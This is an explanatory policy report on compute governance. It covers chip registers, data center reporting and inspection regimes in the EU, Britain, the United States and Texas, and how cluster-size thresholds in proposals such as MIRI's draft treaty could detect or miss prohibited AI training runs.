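# Registering AI Chips and Inspecting Data Centers to Detect Prohibited Training

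## Why a ban on frontier training depends on knowing where the chips are

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that AI models need. In its most demanding form, it helps a country enforce a ban on training AI models above a certain size, or a rule that reserves such training for a single authorized developer. A national regulator must then find out whether anyone is breaking the rule. The regulator can check very little without knowing where the chips are, although their location alone does not show whether prohibited training is taking place.

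### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers run large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. Developers usually start with a long pre-training stage on general data, then refine the model for particular tasks in post-training. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

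AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built to do this arithmetic very fast. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. A cluster is a set of these chips networked to work on one task.

Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. A run's duration is its size divided by the combined working speed of its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an H100 manages about 10^15 FLOP per second in practice, half its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 32 years on one H100, about twelve days on a thousand, and little more than a day on ten thousand. Because developers need large clusters to finish such a run in a practical amount of time, enforcing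 a legal limit on total FLOP depends on finding those clusters.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed instead. The choice seldom changes the ratio much, but a statute would have to specify one. Both definitions rely on a chip's specifications, which can differ from its real performance.

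### Why regulators look to hardware

Code, data and finished models are easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Chips are harder to hide, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the standard case for controlling AI through hardware: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of them are detectable, they are easy to count, and few companies make them.

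The AI chip supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all of the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines TSMC needs to do so. Scher and colleagues stress these bottlenecks but also note that China is building its own supply chain. Nvidia also has serious competition in the United States. Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

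Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore reach most of the capacity through five companies. The rest is harder to reach. In September 2026, the public map in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global capacity, so a capable research group working from the outside had located less than half of the world's total.

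A second reason to act at the training stage is that training needs far more chips than inference. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, yet the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. A government that acts before a dangerous model exists can therefore concentrate on the few places able to produce it, rather than worry about every small cluster that could run a copy.

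### The kind of law at issue

A country might ban all training above a limit, or it might reserve such training to one body. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI development. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for highly capable, general systems.) Every member state would forbid training above a set size on its own territory, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. The paper also sketches a lower threshold, above which national authorities would monitor and audit a run without forbidding it. A related paper, *Taking control* (2023), pairs the same consortium with a global cap on compute.

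Member governments would enforce the ban by ordering cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing, to block oversized runs. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this requires no new domestic monitoring, since cloud providers already track the size of their customers' runs. That seems too optimistic, because a developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider watching it, and some of the largest owners, including Google and Meta, train their own models. Hausenloy and colleagues partly concede this. They note that AI chips are untracked and available to most commercial buyers, so a lasting moratorium would need closer control of hardware, perhaps with a "chip directory". They do not discuss the legislation these measures would require.

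The most detailed current design comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley. MIRI's staff believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, would probably be catastrophic if anyone built it with present methods. One can doubt that and still learn from the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published for the team in November 2025, because it has numbers where most proposals have adjectives. It sets these limits:

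| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper limit is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10^25. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use FLOP as a proxy and leave a margin for better algorithms. The stricter post-training limit is meant for existing models. Between 50 and 100 of them exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. States cannot recall public weights, but they can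 still try to stop anyone from substantially upgrading the models.

In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book, had the same FLOP limits but gave oversight to a new international agency, and a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The later draft removes this default approval and has the United States and China run the governing council.

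The draft treaty leaves much of the work to national governments. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility, where the owner could keep title to the chips. Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents by themselves. For smaller sites, they rely on domestic authorities, who can require reporting, obtain chip distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers and send in the police where they suspect concealment. A purely national ban would require the same work, but without foreign inspectors.

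### Registration, usage reporting and inspection

Such a system gives the state three separate powers. Registration requires chip holders to tell the state who they are and where their chips are. Usage reporting requires operators to declare what the chips are being used for. Inspection lets officials visit sites and check whether the declarations are true.

Chip registries, usage reports and inspections cannot replace one another. Many AI chips can both train models and run them, so even a flawless list of 50,000 chips in one building establishes their capacity but not how they are used. Reports on use come only from operators the regulator already knows about. Inspectors need an address and a declared figure to compare with what they find.

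According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a government can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way if nearly all AI chips are accounted for and are verifiably doing something else. "Nearly all" is a strict standard because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. One percent of that is 150,000, which, if networked into a single cluster, could complete a prohibited 10^24 FLOP run in about two hours. A single country's stock is smaller, but a discrepancy that would be acceptable in ordinary accounting may still be far too large.

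In MIRI's draft, the register lists the location, type and quantity of chips in each covered cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each state updates it at least every 90 days. Operators also declare what workloads they run on the chips, and verifiers may check by rerunning some of them or measuring power and network traffic. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Inspectors can also make challenge inspections at short notice to look into suspected violations that routine visits would miss. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because they expect some owners to refuse to take part and rival states to assume that the other side is hiding chips.

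*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows that strong controls built into the chips might one day make a location register unnecessary. Scher and colleagues think that controls able to withstand a covert attack by a capable state are two to five years of development away. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to such a mechanism in principle, describing it as at least a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst a back door for surveillance of everything the chips compute. It might also drive AI use into an underground market.

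That objection is strong against monitoring inside the chip but weaker against registering owners and inspecting data centers, which require no changes to the hardware. The same work also argues that compute governance is unsuitable for any broad system of domestic frontier regulation, but grants that rules at the data center level can achieve some narrower aims. Enforcing a single numerical limit on training is among the narrowest of these.

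### Why the link to large clusters may weaken

The more serious doubt is about the limit itself, because everything above assumes that training a dangerous model takes a large cluster. Barnett, who works at MIRI and favors keeping the option of a ban open, nonetheless examines how that assumption could fail.

Better algorithms are the most measurable threat. They reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability, and the estimates Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP today is at the MIRI draft's ceiling. At the threefold rate, an equivalent model would need less than 10^22 FLOP, and so escape monitoring altogether, after a little over four years. At the sixtyfold rate, this would take under fourteen months. A legislature could keep up with the slower rate by revising its thresholds every year or so, but most rule-making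 procedures would be too slow for the faster one.

Hausenloy and colleagues also recommend lowering the limit as algorithms improve, but a lower limit requires regulators to find smaller clusters. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, Scher and colleagues calculate, the size of cluster that a regulator must watch shrinks by the same factor. A regulator that watches clusters of 1,000 chips now would have to look for clusters of about a dozen in four years. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks control through hardware would probably be infeasible. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training, a far more intrusive measure than counting chips and one its drafters say they do not relish.

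Improvements in AI models also increasingly come from post-training and from letting them use more computing when they produce an answer (inference), although larger initial training runs still help (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The MIRI limits cover some of this, because they count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as training, but they do not count inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustrative example of an ability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The existing compute-threshold regimes that the paper surveys all impose duties on training and none on inference. Barnett's partial answer is that inference on a dangerous scale may also need large clusters, which a register would already cover.

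Distributed training, which spreads one run over many small sites, could also weaken the link between locating chips and enforcing a ban. So could growth in the number of chips and their owners. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, a register of large clusters can't contain it. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights across many chips, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove that every copy is gone.

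These forecasts are very uncertain, and none of them shows that small clusters can produce a frontier model today. But they do bear on when governments should act. Barnett finds no clear warning sign before too many chips are in unknown locations, and thinks widespread dispersal might be effectively irreversible. His first recommendation is therefore that governments locate existing stockpiles of AI chips now, before deciding whether they want a ban.

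## Registers and reporting duties that data centers already face

A government that took Barnett's advice and tried to locate its AI chips could start with existing records. Energy officials already collect data on how much electricity data centers use, cybersecurity agencies keep lists of the companies that run them, and export officials try to track American chips abroad. Most of these records describe buildings and electricity, so an AI regulator could get addresses and owners from them but would learn very little about training.

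### Europe

The European Union comes closest to having a general register. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report on them every year. Operators sent their first reports to a European database in 2024. The reports give each site's name, owner, operator, municipality, floor area, electricity and water use, data traffic and reuse of waste heat. The European Commission's detailed rules add server capacity, the scheme's closest measure of computing power, but do not require operators to list their processors or describe what the machines compute. The public database shows only aggregate figures, and sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The scheme has no inspectors of its own, so member states enforce it.

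European cybersecurity law lets officials inspect data centers. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires companies that sell data center or cloud services to register with a national authority and provide their addresses, contact details, the countries they serve and the ranges of internet addresses they use. The requirement generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff or 10 million euros in turnover, regardless of what hardware they own. Authorities may inspect the more important companies on site, make random checks, order security audits and demand documents. But these inspectors check defenses against hackers, so a data center with good security could pass while hosting a prohibited training run.

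NIS2's definition of a data center service also excludes sites that companies run only for their own use. Hausenloy and colleagues' plan to rely on cloud providers has the same gap. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill partly closes that gap. As introduced in November 2025, it would extend the country's 2018 network-security rules, which already allow inspections, to data centers with a rated computing load of 1 megawatt or more. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a site that serves only its owner. Regulators would learn who operates these sites and hear of serious security incidents. But the bill is a security measure and has no category for AI chips or training runs.

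### The miners' lawsuit and the slow American survey

The United States has no comparable national register. To estimate the electricity use of the largest American data centers, a Harvard-led team started with 675 candidate sites from a commercial vendor's list and confirmed 403 of them with satellite images and building maps. The team had to infer the sites' consumption from their capacity because, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*, nobody officially counts what they draw from the grid.

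The federal government had tried to start such a count in early 2024 with cryptocurrency miners, whose data centers also run specialized chips around the clock. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, obtained emergency clearance to make miners report their electricity use, which let it skip the public comment period that the Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires for new forms. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in federal court in Texas. They claimed the survey was rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. A judge temporarily blocked the survey in February 2024, and about a week later the EIA agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had already received.

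The emergency procedure failed in this case, but that does not show that Washington lacks the power to demand such data. A letter from the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren points out that a 1974 statute lets the EIA require information from facilities that are major energy consumers. An AI regulator would be tempted to use the same emergency procedure, since it would want its first count before anyone had time to move chips, but a statute that expressly authorizes a fast count would be safer.

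The EIA has since moved slowly. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot studies, covering Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with the District of Columbia, and identified 196 companies to approach, according to EIA (2026). Each company was asked to describe only one data center. The questions included "server metrics" as well as electricity use and site characteristics. In a reply that the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in April, the EIA's administrator wrote that the agency planned a mandatory survey after the pilots.

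On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872, for every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. It expects about 1,400 respondents. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the White House budget office must still approve the form.

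Even a compulsory EIA-872 would be of limited use for enforcing a training ban. The EIA proposes to collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality statute, which restricts them to statistical purposes unless the respondent consents to another use. The statute expressly rules out regulation and law enforcement. An AI regulator could read the published totals but could not find out from the EIA which companies had filed, or compare a company's answers with its own register. Companies may answer more frankly because of this protection, and removing it could make their answers less frank, so a government would do better to collect separate data for enforcement.

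Utilities also hold records on data centers, and these may be harder to evade than a questionnaire because data centers need power. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of the electricity industry. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that federal energy regulators have approved a proposal for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, under which utilities must report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads.

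The new act also directs those regulators to revise transmission prices for computing facilities. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* reports that the pricing provision covers sites used for AI training, AI deployment, cryptocurrency mining and other software services. That grouping makes sense for dividing the cost of power lines, but it puts a site running prohibited training in the same category as a Bitcoin mine.

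### Texas asks 250 questions

Texas has gone further than the federal government. Since 2025 it has required cryptocurrency miners to register with the state's Public Utility Commission if they have more than 75 megawatts of flexible load, meaning demand they can cut when the grid is short of power. They must report their location, ownership and expected peak demand. The rule applies only to mining, so the operator of an AI data center of the same size would not have to register under it.

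The audit of data centers that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August 2026 is much broader. It covers 461 projects, some not yet built. Of these, 247 have requested at least 75 megawatts from the Texas grid and 214 have requested between 25 and 75. The grid operator, ERCOT, sent them more than 250 questions, listed in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). The nine sections cover subjects such as finance, water, cooling, power supply and ownership, but no section is devoted to chips or workloads. ERCOT must also confirm that large projects waiting for a connection are real, for example by checking leases, deeds and permits, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

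By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had replied, while less than a third of companies had answered an earlier state survey on water use (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). The surveys differ in several ways, but an obvious explanation is that the governor had paused grid approvals for new large projects until the audit was complete. A company that has ordered chips but cannot power them has a strong reason to respond. An AI regulator could also make grid approval for new sites depend on reporting, though this would put less pressure on sites that already have power.

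Companies were far less willing to let the public see their answers. ERCOT had promised to keep individual replies confidential, then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By December 3, the developers of only six projects had said they were open to this, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). An ERCOT official thought exact locations were part of the problem and offered to publish the county instead. A chip register needs exact locations, so this reluctance is a reason to keep it closed to the public.

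ERCOT was due to present its findings on December 17. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centers.

### Three bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214 in March 2026 to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Of the American measures discussed here, it has the broadest powers of verification. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) treats connected sites under common control as one data center, so a company could not escape by dividing a campus among subsidiaries. A site qualifies in either of two ways:

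- its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined;
- it exceeds 20 megawatts and can either deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

The physical test is a good choice because AI servers use far more power per rack than ordinary servers, and an official can check the cabling and pipes without knowing what the machines compute. The test will still cover some scientific supercomputers.

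The bill requires the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering topics such as energy, water, wages, noise and cooling chemicals, but not chip counts or training runs. To verify the information, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no procedure for entering sites, so it is unclear when inspectors would need a warrant. Leaving out chips would also make the moratorium harder to enforce. If a company replaced its old servers with faster ones, an inspector would need an earlier inventory to prove an illegal upgrade, and the bill does not require anyone to keep one.

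Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a narrower reporting bill, H.R. 9183, in June 2026. It would require operators of facilities above 50 megawatts that house equipment for AI training, inference or deployment to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the "full range of environmental impacts". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the EPA would first ask an operator that had not reported to correct the failure, and could impose a penalty only once the report was six months overdue. The penalty would depend on the facility's size and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no amount and authorizes no extra money for the agency. A six-month grace period may be reasonable for pollution data, but it could not work for a training ban, because a site of this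 size can finish a prohibited run within a day.

The bill closest to a training ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw developing and deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator and its rules are in place. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The summary mentions no chip register, no power to enter data centers and no FLOP limit. The bill's prohibition depends on what a system can do or could "easily be modified" to do, which is hard to establish before training has finished. The only hardware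 measure the summary names is export controls, as part of a policy to extend the ban to other countries.

All three bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. The next Congress will be friendlier to the bills, since the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But Trump can still veto legislation, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

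Of the three, the environmental reporting duty probably has the best chance of passing, because members of both parties worry about how data centers affect electricity bills and local resources. But even popular bills can stall. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on the grid costs of data centers above 100 megawatts, and Senate Democrats then blocked it. Chip-export provisions, including the location checks in the Chip Security Act, may advance sooner if Congress attaches them to the annual defense bill.

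### How many chips fit under a megawatt threshold

A rough conversion shows how much computing these thresholds would let through. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt of computing equipment can run about 800 of the chips. Combined with Scher and colleagues' assumption of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, this gives the time that a site just below each threshold would need to reach their 10^24 FLOP limit:

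| Threshold | Where it applies | H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kilowatts | EU energy reports | 400 | 29 days |
| 1 megawatt | EIA-872 (proposed); British bill | 800 | 14 days |
| 20 megawatts | S. 4214, physical test | 16,000 | 17 hours |
| 25 megawatts | Texas audit | 20,000 | 14 hours |
| 50 megawatts | H.R. 9183; utilities' large-load register | 40,000 | 7 hours |
| 75 megawatts | Texas register of miners | 60,000 | 5 hours |

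Where a law counts the power of the whole site, including cooling, the number of chips is somewhat lower, but this hardly matters because the differences between the rows are so large. The European and proposed EIA thresholds would cover most sites able to finish such a run within a few weeks, while those common in American energy policy are far too high to do so. Even the European threshold is 25 times the power of the 16-chip clusters that Scher and colleagues want states to find. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt, so a threshold fixed in megawatts exempts more computing with each generation.

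Lowering the thresholds would add more buildings to the list without showing which ones hold AI chips or train models. A 30-megawatt site may store video and contain no AI chips. Annual electricity totals are too coarse to reveal training. A two-week training run takes up about 4% of the year, so a site that spent the other fifty weeks answering chatbot queries could report much the same consumption as one that never trained anything.

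### The export rule that counted chips

Export control is the exception, because officials who license the sale of chips have to count them. In early 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, drafted a rule for AI chips sold to buyers anywhere abroad. The department never published it, so accounts depend on leaks to the press. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the draft sorted buyers by how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, they wanted:

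- Below 1,000 chips, a buyer could expect a lighter procedure, probably with conditions attached.
- Above 1,000, it would probably need American approval before it could even seek a license, and would have to disclose the data center's purpose, its tenants and possibly the architecture of the models.
- Above 200,000, the buyer's government would have to give security assurances, and the buyer would have to invest in American AI.

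According to the Fudan analysis, American officials would also visit foreign data centers, inspect the servers and read their operating logs. This prediction rests partly on the analysis's own interpretation of how the bureau already checks on exported goods, so the site visits are less certain than the tiers.

As written, this was much closer to what a training ban needs than any of the energy surveys. It combined a chip count with questions about how the chips were used and, if the reports are right, a visit. Its lowest tier would still have been too lenient, because a thousand H100s are enough for a prohibited run and a GB300 is considerably faster than an H100.

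Bloomberg reported on the draft on March 5, 2026, and the White House budget office listed it as withdrawn on March 13. One White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position on export controls. Saif Khan, a former security official in the Biden administration, said the draft could slow the spread of the technology, but he thought a worldwide license requirement was too broad and suspected that the administration wanted it as leverage over allies. These objections concern trade and diplomacy, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether companies would tolerate a domestic count of their chips. The draft would have imposed no duty on an American company buying chips for a data center in Ohio, although a 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have required domestic companies to report large AI clusters.

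## How large a cluster must be before it is registered

The 2024 proposal applied only to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would require owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 6,300 times lower.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule. Officials compare a quantity with a fixed value, and anyone above that value faces more scrutiny. The quantity has to be a compromise between what lawmakers worry about and what officials can measure. For cluster registration, lawmakers worry that a cluster could train a prohibited model in a practical amount of time. Officials can measure the cluster's speed, memory, network links, power draw and ownership, but none of these is a perfect indicator of whether it could do so.

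### Speed, location and cables

MIRI's draft agreement has the most exact definition so far. As first published, it covered any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or 15,840 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, if the set met any one of three conditions:

- the chips are physically co-located;
- the connections between separate servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
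- the chips are networked to perform workloads together.

(The current text says 15,824 trillion, because it rates each H100 at 989 trillion instead of 990.)

Computing speed is the natural starting point because it determines how long a training run takes, and using it means lawmakers don't have to list every AI chip. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced processors, so they count any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI. Enough gaming cards in one room would qualify, as would every supercomputer. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are over the limit, but two are not, because they hold exactly 16 chips and the definition requires more than 16.

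The co-location test sensibly counts chips in the same place even if no cable joins them, because an owner could connect them after an inspector leaves. But the draft does not define "co-located" or mention ownership. If three tenants of a commercial data center each keep one eight-chip server there, the building holds a covered cluster of 24 chips, although no tenant has more than eight. A national law could require the building's operator to register the cluster and name the tenants.

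Conversely, a company that keeps 16 chips in each of fifty buildings has 800 chips, but no building has enough to require registration under a co-location test. S. 4214's rule on common control would combine those sites if they were connected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) goes further and treats thousands of high-end chips as one large-scale cluster even when they are spread over many locations. But companies can cheaply evade an ownership test by using shell companies, unless the law counts chips by who actually controls them. Such a test could also require a university to register because four unrelated departments each own a server.

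According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose the 25-gigabit limit because they wanted a figure below the speed of AI hardware connections but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data center. Modern data centers use links of 400 gigabits per second or more, while the average American household downloads at about 0.3 gigabits per second.

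But training no longer always needs fast links. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models large runs over connections of 0.1 gigabits per second, 250 times slower than the limit. The joint-work condition formally covers such a run, but MIRI concedes that the owner of one small site could deny that the site was part of anything larger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise notes that before anyone can treat a small cluster as safe, someone has to verify that its outgoing bandwidth is too low for it to join a bigger one.

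It also matters whether a cluster must meet all of a law's conditions or only one. The American executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at both 10^20 operations per second and network links of 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The 2024 proposal raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second. When a rule requires both, the owner of a very powerful cluster can avoid reporting it by installing slower cables. In MIRI's draft, any one of the three conditions is enough, which is harder to evade but covers more innocent owners.

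### Why MIRI added a memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI amended the definition so that a cluster also counts if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the processors. That is the memory of 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

Speed alone was a poor measure because a slower chip can have as much memory as a faster one. Nvidia's older A100 can have the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but does less than a third as much arithmetic per second. An owner could keep 50 A100s at one site, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory, and stay just under the speed limit. At Rahman's prices, those 50 chips cost $350,000, less than the $400,000 for 16 H100s.

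Rahman lists the largest sets of various chips that fit under the speed limit. Applying the memory limit to them gives the last column here:

| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Their total memory | Most chips under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 |
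| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 GB | 13 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 GB | 17 |

Memory matters most to someone trying to train a model across many unregistered sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so the site's memory caps the model's size. Rahman estimates that the new limit reduces the size of the largest model that fits from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader can then train a small model on far more data than is efficient, which wastes computing power, or split a larger model between sites, which requires compressing what the sites send each other and loses some quality.

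Rahman calculates that the amendment would force an evader to operate about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50%. In an earlier blog post, MIRI also gives the factor of five but claims that the cost "nearly doubles". Rahman puts the hardware for such a run at about $31 million under the speed limit alone, so the amendment would raise it to about $46 million by the first estimate and nearly $62 million by the second. Neither work explains the discrepancy. The blog post refers only to "frontier-scale models", so its estimate may be for a run of a different size. The 50% estimate is better because it is more recent and applies to a specified amount of training, but both come from a simulator that extrapolates well beyond any published experiment of this kind.

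Neither increase would stop a developer who already has $31 million to spend on an illegal model. The extra sites probably matter more, since each one needs premises, equipment and people who might reveal the project.

Rahman considers the burden on everyone else minimal, but the argument for this is weak. Rahman writes at one point that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more, usually 17 or more chips, would have to register, which contradicts the paper's limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Rahman also notes that a standard server has 640 gigabytes, which is true of a server with eight H100s. But the chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 racks have 192 gigabytes each, by Rahman's own figures, so seven of them exceed the memory limit and eight also exceed the speed limit. A laboratory could therefore own two eight-chip H100 servers without registering, but would have to register even one eight-chip server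 that used the newer chips.

The definition also needs clearer wording. MIRI's blog post describes the new limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind used in data center chips, but the definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which could also include the ordinary graphics memory in a film studio's rendering farm. Rahman assumes that rendering farms are exempt, but a statute should state this explicitly.

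### What sixteen chips can do

How long a run takes depends partly on utilization, the share of the chips' rated speed that the developer achieves. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 6.3×10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in MIRI's draft, in about 18 days and the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in five years.

If the same chips run at half their rated 8-bit speed, which is Scher and colleagues' more generous assumption, they need 7.3 days and two years respectively. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a 730-day run unprecedentedly long and says it might be detected.

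Two years may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Developers avoid very long runs today because a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods and a bigger budget, will overtake them. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At current rates T is about four and a half months, but an international ban would slow all three kinds of growth. If hardware improved by 6% a year, software improved by 50% and spending grew by 3%, T would rise to about 740 days, just long enough for 16 H100s to finish a prohibited run. The ban would make slow cheating more worthwhile, so the 16-chip threshold has almost no margin under the drafters' assumptions about utilization.

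Other proposals set the line much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare several, including *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which both require licenses above one cluster speed and prohibit clusters above another. Converted at the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, the lines compare as follows:

| Rule | Operations per second | H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
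|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: registration | 1.6×10^16 | 16 | 5 years |
| *A Narrow Path*: license | 10^17 | 100 | 10 months |
| *Keep the Future Human*: license | 10^18 | 1,000 | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path*: prohibition | 10^19 | 10,000 | 3 days |
| *Keep the Future Human*: prohibition; 2024 US proposal: reporting | 10^20 | 100,000 | 7 hours |

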